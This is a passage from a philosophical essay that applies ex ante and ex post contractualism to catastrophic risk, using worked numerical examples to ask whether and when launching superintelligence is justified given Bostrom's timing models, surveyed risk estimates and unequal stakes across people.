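The two views come apart again if a catastrophe would leave survivors. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one of the ten will die, and everyone else will get a life worth 9 whether or not this happens. Each person's risk of death is 2 percent, so the gamble is worth 0.98 × 9, or 8.82, to each, and on the ex ante view we should take it. On the discounted ex post view, the complaint against gambling is 20 percent of 8, or 1.6. There will certainly be survivors, who would lose 1 if we played safe, so we should refuse. (If survivors of a disaster got only 8, the complaint against safety would fall to 0.8, and neither verdict would change.)

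With these values, the discounted view rules out any gamble with more than a one in eight chance of a disaster that would leave survivors. An ex ante contractualist accepts the gamble if each person's own risk of death is below one in nine. The views therefore conflict when a disaster is fairly likely but would kill only a small part of the population.

The share of people who would die makes no difference to the discounted view as long as somebody survives. If the same choices affected eight billion people, a 20 percent chance that one person would die would still give a complaint of 1.6 against 1, so we would have to refuse. A 10 percent chance that everyone would die would give 0.8 against 0.9, so we could go ahead. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in the first case and 800 million in the second.

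It is very hard to accept that the first gamble is forbidden and the second allowed. An ex post contractualist can explain the difference, because in the first somebody might die so that others could gain, while in the second nobody could gain at a dead person's expense. But most of us would think that anyone who reached this verdict had overlooked something important about the second gamble. An ex ante contractualist may take both gambles, but she at least prefers the first, which is worth almost 9 to each person, to the second, which is worth 8.1.

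### Equal risks and large disasters

Economists and decision analysts have studied a related conflict without contractualism. Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that people must be "risk prone" about deaths if they evaluate policies by the number of deaths and, other things being equal, prefer to balance risks evenly across individuals. They would prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to the certainty of one. This conflicts with aversion to catastrophes.

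Suppose one person faces a 20 percent risk of death and another faces none. If each instead faces an independent 10 percent risk, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but the chance that nobody dies rises from 80 to 81 percent, and the chance that both die rises from 0 to 1 percent. Someone who especially wants to avoid losing both people therefore has a reason to leave all the risk with one of them.

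Ex ante contractualists prefer Vaccine 2, with its equal risks, to Vaccine 3, even though more than 1,000 children might die under Vaccine 2. With a million independent risks, the number of deaths will almost certainly be close to 1,000, so the extra danger is negligible, but it isn't negligible when the risks are linked.

Most people may not share the preference for equality. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested whether people are indifferent between the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N and independent risks of 1/N for everyone. This is the choice between the first and second versions of the ten-person gamble, where independent risks give a 35 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. A majority were averse to catastrophe, at least in this kind of choice. The discounted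 ex post view implies the opposite preference, for independent risks, because the strongest complaint against the gamble is 5.2 when the risks are independent and 8 when exactly one person will die.

A contractualist also can't object to an all-or-none risk as unfair. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler 1985) distinguishes ex ante risk equity, which is equality in the process that leads to deaths, from equality in the deaths themselves. If everyone will live or die together, each person has the same chance beforehand and the same fate afterwards, so the risk is equal in both senses. It is also the most catastrophic way to distribute a given expected number of deaths. Anyone who thinks this makes the risk worse needs a reason other than fairness or the strength of any one person's complaint.

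### How strong is a claim to protection?

Discounting makes it easier to justify exposing everyone to a small shared risk and harder to justify spending money to remove one. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a philanthropist named Arthur who can fund either a treatment for ten patients or AI security research for a country of 100 million people. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Everyone in the country faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve this risk to five in ten million. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment.

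On the ex ante view, Arthur should treat the patients, because each of them has about two million times as much at stake as any member of the public. An ex post contractualist could choose the research if the risks to the 100 million were independent. About 50 people would then almost certainly die without it, and their complaints would be as strong as the patients' and more numerous. But a catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so, as Curran points out, there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Each of the 100 million has a complaint against death that we must discount by 99.99995 percent. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints in this way also has to treat the patients.

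Some opponents of aggregation allow many people's complaints to outweigh a stronger one if each is nearly as serious. They would save ten people from quadriplegia, for example, rather than one from death. Curran argues that they can't choose the research either, because the public's complaints are too weak to be relevant to the patients'. Her test is whether a person may refuse to help somebody else in order to avoid such a small risk to herself. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will kill Harry as he crosses. Most of us think he must cross. Since he can't put so small a risk ahead of the child's life, Curran thinks the public can't put their small risks ahead of the patients' lives.

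Kacper Kowalczyk suggested avoiding this by deciding which complaints are relevant at full strength, and only then discounting them. Death from an AI catastrophe is clearly relevant to death from an illness, so 100 million discounted complaints could then outweigh ten undiscounted ones. Curran replies with a variant of her flight path case in which only one person lives on the island. If we compared complaints at full strength first, every traveller's convenience would be irrelevant next to the islander's death, and we could never impose even the tiniest risk of death for a lesser benefit. That seems a good reason to discount complaints before deciding which are relevant.

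The same reasoning applies to ordinary disasters, which makes it harder to accept. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing the ten million inhabitants of a city. We can either make the city safe or save Donald, who is dying of an illness elsewhere. Making the city safe would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet on both views we have to save Donald. Curran admits that this conclusion is hard for contractualists to accept.

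Curran suggests that an ex post contractualist could judge a whole programme of such projects instead. Suppose a government can protect 100 cities, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of disaster. The chance that at least one project will save a city is then 99.4 percent, so somebody has an almost undiscounted complaint against cancelling the programme. The argument is weaker if the chance of saving anyone is only 70 percent. Curran also notes that a useless project could be justified as part of the programme, so long as adding it did no harm. She doubts that the approach could support work on extinction risks, because it would need too many projects. If each reduced the chance of a catastrophe by five in ten million, it would take more than nine million independent projects to reach a 99 percent chance of preventing one.

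Curran's second suggestion concerns why a project is unlikely to save anybody. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives whenever there is an earthquake, so their chance of doing so rises over a longer period. By contrast, we can't do much to control the distant future, however long we wait. This contrast is helpful against her main target, longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to people who will live thousands of years from now.

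It doesn't help a developer who is deciding whether to create a danger. Arthur can barely change the public's risk, but a developer who would expose everybody to a 10 percent risk of death can remove all of that risk by not going ahead. Before we consider what she might gain, each person's complaint against the gamble is a tenth as strong as a complaint against certain death, rather than one two-millionth as strong.

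Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* makes a similar argument on the ex ante view. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation, and AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bednets. The argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of comparatively tiny ones, as when we rescue Jones from the transmitter room.
2. The same applies to chances of harm. If Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1 percent chance each, we should remove Amy's risk rather than theirs, although their risks add up to four times as many expected deaths.
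3. Bednets greatly reduce some people's risk of death in comparison with work against extinction, which gives everyone a tiny reduction. So we should buy bednets.

The third step is an empirical claim, and Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI could take priority if the risk of extinction is high enough and we can reduce it by enough. It adds that the danger has to threaten people alive now, that a common estimate is that such work might reduce the risk by one in 10,000, and that experts disagree widely about the risk.

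The comparison also depends on whether we consider only the children who will get a net or all those who might. Suppose a net lowers a child's risk of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That reduction is fifty times as large as the one in 10,000 from work against extinction. But a donor usually doesn't know which children will get the nets, and Rethink Priorities compares donating to choosing recipients at random in some region. If only one child in 100 there gets a net, each child's risk falls by one in 20,000, half as much as from the work against extinction. An ex ante contractualist who wants to recommend bednets therefore has to explain why we should consider only the children who will get them.

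### People who would never exist

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent the birth of all the people who would have lived later. A utilitarian who adds up all present and future happiness may think this is by far the worst thing about extinction. A contractualist has trouble counting it at all, because every complaint must belong to someone, and these people would never exist.

Zameska's account of contractualism explains the difficulty. When contractualists don't know whom a principle will affect, they consider it from generic standpoints, such as that of a pedestrian or a patient. Zameska treats these standpoints as a way to think about real people whom we can't identify, so we can ignore a standpoint if we know that nobody occupies it.

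Suppose you must either aim a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger once, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Either way, there is a one-in-six chance that you will kill somebody. Zameska thinks you must destroy the box. The person facing the revolver certainly exists, so you owe them a justification, and if you shoot and the box is empty, you will have endangered a real person for nobody's sake. Many people will see no moral difference between the two options. But if Zameska is right at least about boxes that we know to be empty, then nobody can reject a gamble from the standpoint of people whom extinction would prevent from existing, since in that outcome nobody occupies that standpoint.

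This doesn't exclude all unborn people. A catastrophe in forty years would kill people who will be born next year. We know there will be such people, though we can't name them, and they stand to lose as much as anyone alive today.

Rethink Priorities also supposes, for the sake of argument, that merely possible people have claims on us, and it discounts each claim by the person's chance of existing. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so if all combinations were equally likely, a given couple would have about a 1 in 700 quadrillion chance of having any particular child. After that discount, any claim to be born would be far too weak to matter.

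Hare has suggested that we could instead owe a justification to "future people", whoever they turn out to be. Rethink Priorities objects that most of us don't care about justifying ourselves to people in the distant future, and contractualists were supposed to explain why we care about morality. I doubt that most of us are so indifferent, since many people would be ashamed to bury poison that would kill whoever lived on the site in a thousand years. But Hare's suggestion doesn't help with extinction, because if everyone died, there would be no future people to owe a justification to.

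Curran avoids these questions by assuming that future people have claims just as living people do and that our choices don't affect how many future people there will be. Their claims are still weak, because we can't be confident of doing much for any one of them. If a contractualist drops the second assumption, counting only some of future people's complaints can give strange results.

Suppose that if the gamble succeeds, living people will have lives worth 9, and their descendants will have lives worth 12 instead of 8. The descendants can complain if we play safe, but if we gamble and everyone dies, they will never exist to complain. With a 30 percent risk of extinction, the strongest discounted complaint against safety is 70 percent of 4, or 2.8, and the strongest against gambling is 30 percent of 8, or 2.4. So on the discounted ex post view we should gamble, even though this lowers each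 living person's prospects from 8 to 6.3. Parfit's non-identity problem offers a way to avoid this conclusion. Our choices affect who will be born, and a technology as important as advanced AI would probably lead to different people being born. If so, most of the descendants who would live if we played safe would not have existed if we had gambled, so they can't complain that the gamble would have given them better lives.

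Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what we owe to each other, so a contractualist can still think that extinction would be terrible without thinking that it would wrong anyone who never lived. This would give her a reason against the all-or-none gamble that doesn't apply when exactly one of the ten people will die and hardly applies when their risks are independent. Frick's additional principle about total well-being could also count against a gamble that improves every living person's prospects, but only if the total included lives that would never begin. Contractualism was not designed to say how much weight those lives should have.

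## Whether AI development improves each person's prospects

For people alive now, the ex ante Pareto principle applies to advanced AI only if developing it improves every person's prospects, not just the average person's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case that AI would improve people's prospects. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field.) He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

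### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease, whereas opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of dying on any given day. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks we are all in a similar position, since 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. A superintelligence that shared our aims could find cures for disease and ageing, and could help us avoid wars and defend ourselves against new bioweapons.

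The comparison with surgery fits an 85-year-old with a failing heart much better than a healthy ten-year-old. A hospital would operate only on the 85-year-old, but launching a superintelligence would expose both of them to its risks. The heart patient also decides for herself whether to have the operation, whereas hardly anybody would have a say in the launch.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Launching later is also possible, but it puts the interests of the young and the old in conflict. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age of the world's population. With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that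 rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody at once, launching gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

When a reader took the model to mean that we should accept a 97 percent risk of extinction, Bostrom replied that it shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under the given assumptions, and that it leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people. He also says that even his more elaborate models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

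He adds that x can also stand for the share of the population that we expect the launch to kill. This makes no difference on the ex ante view, but an ex post contractualist would object far more strongly to a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people for the sake of the survivors.

### How the threshold changes

The 97 percent threshold doesn't depend much on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 200 years instead, the threshold would still be 80 percent. But it falls far if the gain is modest. If ageing proves too hard to reverse and superintelligence adds only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If ordinary medicine would have added ten of those years anyway, it is 1 − 50/60, or 17 percent.

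The threshold also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. Suppose someone discounts future years at 3 percent a year and faces a constant yearly risk of death m. Her remaining life is worth 1/(m + 0.03) in today's years. With an average of 40 years left, m is 0.025 and her life is worth 18.2. With an average of 1,400 years left, it is worth 32.6, so she should accept a risk of up to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 percent. At this discount rate, about 95 percent of the value of a 1,400-year life comes from its first century, so the later years add little reason to accept the risk.

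Even 44 percent may be too high, because it assumes the same risk of death every year, whereas most deaths come late in life. If a person were sure to live exactly 40 more years, her remaining life would be worth 23.3 at the same discount rate, and the threshold would be 28 percent. For a child sure to live another 70 years, it would be 10 percent.

Many philosophers think it is irrational to care less about a year of one's life just because it comes later. If they are right, these lower thresholds reflect a mistake. But it isn't obviously irrational to care less about someone a thousand years from now who will have your name but remember almost nothing of your present life.

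### Attitudes to risk

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would double their remaining lifespan on heads and kill them immediately on tails. To allow for this, he makes the value of x years of life proportional to x^0.74, so each further year adds a little less than the one before. He takes the exponent from studies in health economics, which typically find values between 0.65 and 0.85. The table shows how this changes the highest acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left, assuming constant mortality.

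| If the launch succeeds | Discount rate | Highest risk, every year counts equally | Highest risk, Bostrom's risk-averse formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97 percent | 93 percent |
| 1,400 years | 3 percent | 44 percent | 35 percent |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 3 percent | 72 percent | 61 percent |
| 60 years | None | 33 percent | 26 percent |
| 60 years | 3 percent | 15 percent | 11 percent |

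The risk-averse formula still allows fairly large risks. Someone who follows it would refuse the coin toss, but would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in return for doubling her remaining years. Suppose a more cautious person would accept at most a 10 percent chance for the same gain. Her exponent is about 0.15, and her threshold for a 1,400-year life is 42 percent rather than 93 percent. If she also discounts at 3 percent a year, her threshold is 8 percent.

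People differ in their attitudes to risk. Tobey Scharding argues in *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2021) that some people could reasonably reject the level of risk that the ex ante view permits, because that view ignores how cautious they are. Scharding proposes calculating the average attitude to risk in a population and permitting only risks that fit it.

Relying on the average risk that people would accept is odd for a contractualist. If three people would accept risks of 5, 10 and 45 percent, the average is 20 percent, and the first two could complain that we exposed them to far more risk than they would have accepted. We could instead measure each person's prospects by her own attitude to risk, as a careful guardian would. The developer would then have to satisfy the most cautious person in the world before claiming that a launch improved everybody's prospects.

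### From the average person to everyone

People also differ in how much they have to lose. If a successful launch would add 20 years to everybody's life, a person with L years left should accept a risk of up to 20/(L + 20). That is 22 percent for someone with 70 years left and 71 percent for someone with 8. At a risk of 30 percent, the average person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but the life expectancy of someone with 70 years left would fall to 63, so the ex ante Pareto principle would not apply.

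Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. He thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally want an earlier AI launch. He notes that citizens of whichever country leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions outside his paper. In his models, a successful launch immediately reduces everyone's risk of death, but in reality several groups might bear the risk of a launch and gain little.

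Some people don't want what superintelligence would offer. Jeb, the Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, might well refuse treatment that let him live for centuries. If launching superintelligence carried a 10 percent risk of killing him, it would reduce his expected remaining life from 40 years to 36 and give him nothing he valued.

Others may think people gain little from living much beyond seventy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. So most of them still wanted to live, even in poor health.

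But the same answers suggest that better health alone would not justify a large risk. If a patient values eleven months in excellent health no more than twelve in her present state, excellent health makes each year at most one-eleventh more valuable to her. By Bostrom's formula, she should accept a risk of at most 1 − 11/12, or about 8 percent, to get it. So someone who accepts the full cup view and expects to reach seventy anyway might reject a 10 percent risk, unless superintelligence would improve her life in other ways.

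Very ill people might also be worse off. Bostrom says that a patient close to death has the most reason to want AI developed quickly, which is true if the cure arrives at once. If doctors need five years to develop and test it, a patient with six months to live will almost certainly die first. She would be risking those six months for other people's benefit.

### The smallest sufficient share

We can work out how much each person would have to gain. Let L be the value of her remaining life without superintelligence, p the risk that the launch kills her, and G what she gains if it succeeds. Her prospects improve if

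(1 − p)(L + G) > L,

which means that G must be greater than pL/(1 − p). At a 10 percent risk, someone with 40 years left must gain more than 4.4 years, or something of equal value to her.

| Risk of death | 8 years left | 40 years left | 70 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 month | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5 percent | 5 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 percent | 11 months | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
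| 25 percent | 2.7 years | 13.3 years | 23.3 years |
| 50 percent | 8 years | 40 years | 70 years |

The gain can come from better years rather than extra ones. At a 10 percent risk, it would be enough for each of a person's remaining years to become a little more than a ninth better, however many she had left. The gains can also be unequal. A launch could make a developer enormously rich and still improve everyone else's prospects.

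But each person's share of the benefits has to make up for all her losses. If losing her job to superintelligence were as bad for someone as losing three years of life, she would need to gain 7.4 years instead of 4.4. A cautious person would also need more. On Bostrom's risk-averse formula, someone with 40 years left would need 6.1 extra years at a 10 percent risk, and the person who would accept at most a 10 percent risk to double her lifespan would need 40 extra years.

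Her prospects also depend on how likely she is to receive treatment. Suppose treatment would add 20 years to her life, but her government might not provide it. At a 10 percent risk, she would need more than a 22 percent chance of getting it after a successful launch to gain in expectation. If treatment would give her a 1,400-year life, a one in 300 chance would be enough, provided she didn't discount the extra years. So Bostrom's long lifespans make it easy to argue that everyone gains in expectation, even if most people in poor countries would probably never receive treatment. An ex ante contractualist who found that unacceptable would need some further principle about fairness.

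A developer could instead compensate people before the launch. The compensation would then need to be worth only pL, or 4 years in the 10 percent case, because people would have it whether or not the launch succeeded. But the developer would have to give eight billion people several years' worth of well-being before earning anything from superintelligence, so in practice it would have to rely on promises. People should value these promises at less than face value if they doubt that the developer, or the superintelligence itself, would keep them.

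### Estimates of the risk

Whether the launch meets these thresholds depends on the size of the risk, which is extremely uncertain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people, ranging from under 0.01 percent for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, estimates 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimates 10 to 25 percent.

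On LeCun's estimate, someone with 40 years left would need to gain only about a day and a half of life from a successful launch to break even. On Amodei's range she would need between 4.4 and 13.3 years, and on Yampolskiy's figure about 40,000 years, which is far more than Bostrom assumes she would gain.

Such lists combine estimates from different years and of different outcomes. Some people mean human extinction, others any permanent loss of control over the future. The 20 percent listed for Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, dates from 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and he was talking about a catastrophic outcome in general.

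Surveys are more systematic, but they disagree too. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, respondents answered four versions of the question about extinction or similar outcomes. The median answer was 5 percent on three versions and 10 percent on the other.

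On one version of the question, the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority of researchers gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with how an audience at Harvard University answered a similar question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent and their mean was 50.5 percent. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

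We can't simply put these figures into Bostrom's formula, because the researchers were estimating the chance of either extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Disempowered people might survive but have much worse lives, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a launch has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a 40 percent chance of leaving people with 40 years that are half as good, and a 50 percent chance of giving them 60 good years. In expectation, people would get the equivalent of 0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 38 good years, fewer than the 40 they have now. The launch would make their prospects worse, even though a 10 percent risk of death is well below the formula's 33 percent threshold for a 20-year gain.

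The overall risk from superintelligence also differs from the risk if somebody launches it. A researcher who puts the overall risk at 10 percent, and thinks there is an even chance that nobody will ever build superintelligence, is committed to a 20 percent risk if somebody launches it. Someone deciding whether to launch needs the 20 percent figure.

Estimates of risks and benefits also tend to go together. Anyone who expects AI to abolish ageing must think it will be extremely powerful, which is a reason to expect it to be dangerous if something goes wrong. A developer who combines the 1,400 years from people who expect superintelligence with the tiny risk from people who doubt that AI will achieve much has an argument that neither group would accept.

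### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Instead of choosing between the estimates, we might let each person judge her own prospects by her own beliefs. Everybody might then want the launch while disagreeing about the risk. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that such disagreement can matter a great deal. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. A tribute to him, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

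Suppose an AI project will make one of two countries dominant. Each citizen of the dominant country will gain 10, and each citizen of the other will lose 20. Nora lives in one country and Sam in the other, and each is 80 percent sure that their own country will win. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, and wants the project to go ahead. But they can't both be right. Whatever the real probability is, their expected gains must add up to −10, because one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 20, so the project worsens the prospects of at least one of them.

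Mongin argues that anyone who decides on behalf of other people needs a reason to prefer one option. A shared preference is not itself a reason, so the decision-maker has to look at why people hold it. In a case like this, their reasons contradict each other. He concludes only that we can't decide what to do from their agreement alone, not that we should do the opposite.

His own example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their backward way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little more convenience and leave their way of life intact. Public support for AI could be similar if some people welcomed it as the end of work and others as a useful office tool.

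An ex ante contractualist can avoid this problem by judging everyone's prospects with a single set of probabilities. The ex ante Pareto principle is about people's expected well-being, which Mongin distinguishes from what they want. But the contractualist then can't treat people's enthusiasm for AI as proof that it improves their prospects, and she has to say where the probabilities come from.

It is not enough that everyone accepts the probabilities. Mongin shows this with an example about drawing balls from an urn, which we can adapt to AI. Suppose a system will cause a catastrophe only if it has two rare flaws, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of being present. A different team tests for each flaw and reports only its estimate of the overall risk, without seeing the other team's report. Each team finds its flaw, assumes the other is probably absent, and reports a risk of 5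 percent.

Both teams agree that the risk is so low that even a modest gain would justify it. But a regulator who receives the two reports can work out that the catastrophe is certain, because a team that had found nothing would have reported no risk at all. If the teams had seen each other's reports, they would have realised this too. Developers who keep their safety tests secret could therefore all agree on a risk estimate that is far too low.

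Sharing evidence will remove some disagreements, but probably not all. LeCun and Yampolskiy know each other's arguments and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a regulator collects all the evidence and estimates a 10 percent risk for a launch that would add 20 years to everyone's life. A woman with 40 years left can then expect 0.9 × 60, or 54 years, if the launch goes ahead. But she has studied the same evidence and puts the risk at 50 percent, so she expects only 30 years, fewer than she would have without the launch. We can tell her that the launch is in her interest on the best available estimate, but she will reply that the estimate is wrong.

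Contractualists can at least reject a principle under which developers rely on their own estimates. Suppose ten developers could launch, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger. The chance that at least one does so is 65 percent, and that developer is the one most likely to launch. Developers also stand to gain more than most people from a launch, which gives them a motive to be optimistic. So even people who think AI is fairly safe have reason to prefer a principle that requires an independent estimate based on everyone's evidence.

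The woman who puts the risk at 50 percent has reason to prefer that principle too, since it makes a reckless launch less likely. But the independent estimate may still be lower than hers, and the launch may go ahead. We could then tell her that we had estimated the risk in the fairest way we knew, but not that her own beliefs gave her any reason to welcome the launch.

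## Complaints against building AI quickly and against waiting

Even if everyone agreed that launching superintelligence today would be better for them than never launching it, a developer couldn't appeal to the ex ante Pareto principle to justify launching now. Launching in one year or in ten, after more work on safety, might be better still for some of them. Bostrom allows for this in his later models, in which delay lowers the risk of catastrophe but people keep dying of other causes.

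Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if we launch now, and suppose that safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. A person's yearly risk of death is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. Bostrom shows that the launch date that gives her the longest expected life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years from now, or today if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to four people who would each live another 1,400 years on average after a successful launch. The risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth of its current value each year.

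| Years left without superintelligence | Best launch date for that person | Risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Today | 20 percent |
| 20 | In about 6 months | 18 percent |
| 40 | In 3.2 years | 10 percent |
| 70 | In 5.6 years | 6 percent |

No date is best for all four, so the principle doesn't select one, but we can still rule some out. All four would do better with a launch in six years than in twenty, so none could object to moving it up from twenty years to six. Jeb, who wants nothing from superintelligence, would object to both dates. The formula also understates how long healthy children have reason to wait, because it assumes constant mortality.

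Bostrom doubts that concern for one's family changes much. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks that giving extra weight to the badly off would bring the best date forward, partly because the sick are less able to wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

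It is less clear whether an 85-year-old is badly off, since she has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 without a drug, of which there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it just because he has lived less. If we compare whole lifespans instead, old people in rich countries are often worse off than the young, who will benefit from decades of medical progress.

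### One year's delay

Suppose waiting one year would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during that year, or 0.78 percent of a population of eight billion. The average person's chance of living to see a successful launch is 80 percent if we launch now. If we wait, it is 99.22 percent of 81 percent, or 80.4 percent, so waiting is slightly better for the average person.

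Bostrom's model gives the opposite answer because it uses a constant 2.5 percent yearly risk of death, about three times the actual rate, and so overstates the harm of a short delay.

Hugo has a cancer that will kill him within months unless superintelligence saves him. Leila is healthy and almost certain to survive the year. Suppose a life after a successful launch is worth 10 to either of them and death is worth 0, ignoring the few months Hugo has left in any case. If we launch now, each has a prospect worth 8. If we wait, Hugo's falls to 0 and Leila's rises to 8.1. Hugo's complaint against waiting is 8, while Leila's complaint against launching now is 0.1. On the ex ante view, the strongest-complaint rule requires us to launch now.

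A discounted ex post view supports the same conclusion. Suppose a system that is safe to launch now would still be safe next year. An immediate launch would have an 80 percent chance of saving the people who die while we wait, so the strongest complaint against waiting is 80 percent of 10. There is a 1 percent chance that a year's work would have prevented the catastrophe, so the strongest complaint against launching now is 1 percent of 10. Like Otsuka's view, this one discounts only for the chance that there will be no victim, so it doesn't matter whether we know Hugo's name. An ex post contractualist who never discounts would find the two complaints equal. If she let numbers break the tie, she would wait for the sake of the eight billion people whom an immediate launch might kill, even if waiting removed only a one-in-a-trillion risk.

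This example applies the strongest-complaint rule to Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, and neither he nor the contractualists discussed earlier have published it. A utilitarian would choose to wait. Waiting gives up an 80 percent chance of saving 62 million people, or about 50 million lives in expectation, but it protects the other 7.94 billion from an extra 1 percent risk, which saves about 79 million in expectation. So forbidding aggregation favours the faster option here, although many people would expect it to make a theory more cautious about a technology that might kill everyone.

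The rule doesn't always favour speed. Suppose a year's work would cut the risk from 90 to 50 percent. Hugo then loses only a 10 percent chance of rescue by our waiting, a complaint of 1, while Leila's chance of a good outcome rises from 10 to 50 percent, so her complaint against launching now is 4. We should wait. The general condition is

p₀ − p₁ > 1 − p₀,

where p₁ is the risk after the delay. The risk has to fall by more than the chance that an immediate launch would succeed.

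The condition can't hold if the present risk is 50 percent or less. Even if one year's work would reduce a 20 percent risk to zero, Hugo's complaint would be 8 and Leila's 2, so the rule would require launching immediately, with 1.6 billion expected deaths, rather than waiting a year in which 62 million people die. The same reasoning applies to a delay of one day, since somebody is always about to die. Frick faced a smaller version of this problem when his trapped miner had priority over twenty expected deaths, and he would presumably answer again that contractualists need another principle about the total loss of life. But here that principle would have to override the strongest-complaint rule on the main question about AI, which is how long to work on safety first.

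### Whether the cure comes in time

Hugo's complaint assumes that an immediate launch would save him, but new treatments usually arrive too slowly for that. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach many people. Superintelligence might speed up the trials, but some effects of a drug take years to appear.

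Suppose the cure arrives five years after the launch. Hugo will die either way, so he has no complaint against a one-year delay. The people who lose from the delay are those who die in the sixth year, when the early cure would have saved them but the late one has not yet arrived. On the discounted ex post view, it hardly matters that different people lose, because somebody will certainly die in that year, and that person's complaint is 8, the same as Hugo's was.

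On the ex ante view it matters a great deal, because doctors can rarely predict that a patient will live for five years and then die in the sixth. Suppose the person with the most to lose is Edith, who has a 50 percent chance of being alive in five years and a 42 percent chance of being alive in six. If we launch now, her prospect is 80 percent of 50 percent of 10, or 4. If we wait, it is 81 percent of 42 percent of 10, or about 3.4. Her complaint against waiting is about 0.6, which is still six times as strong as Leila's. But in Edith's case we should wait if a year's work would cut the risk from 20 percent to 15 percent, whereas for Hugo's sake we had to launch even if a year would have removed the risk entirely.

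So people have much weaker ex ante complaints against a delay long before the cure than against one shortly before it. Similarly, the mining company could justify buying safety equipment in January, but not in June, when it knew who was trapped. Anyone who thinks the company should have acted the same way in both months will be suspicious of this argument for delaying early.

### Endangering people and failing to save them

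The example also treats Hugo's claim to be saved and Leila's objection to being put in danger as equally strong when both have the same amount at stake. Most people treat these differently. If Leila could give a stranger an 80 percent chance of survival by taking a 1 percent risk of death herself, we would admire her for doing it, but many of us would not think she had to. Imposing that risk on her without asking seems even harder to justify.

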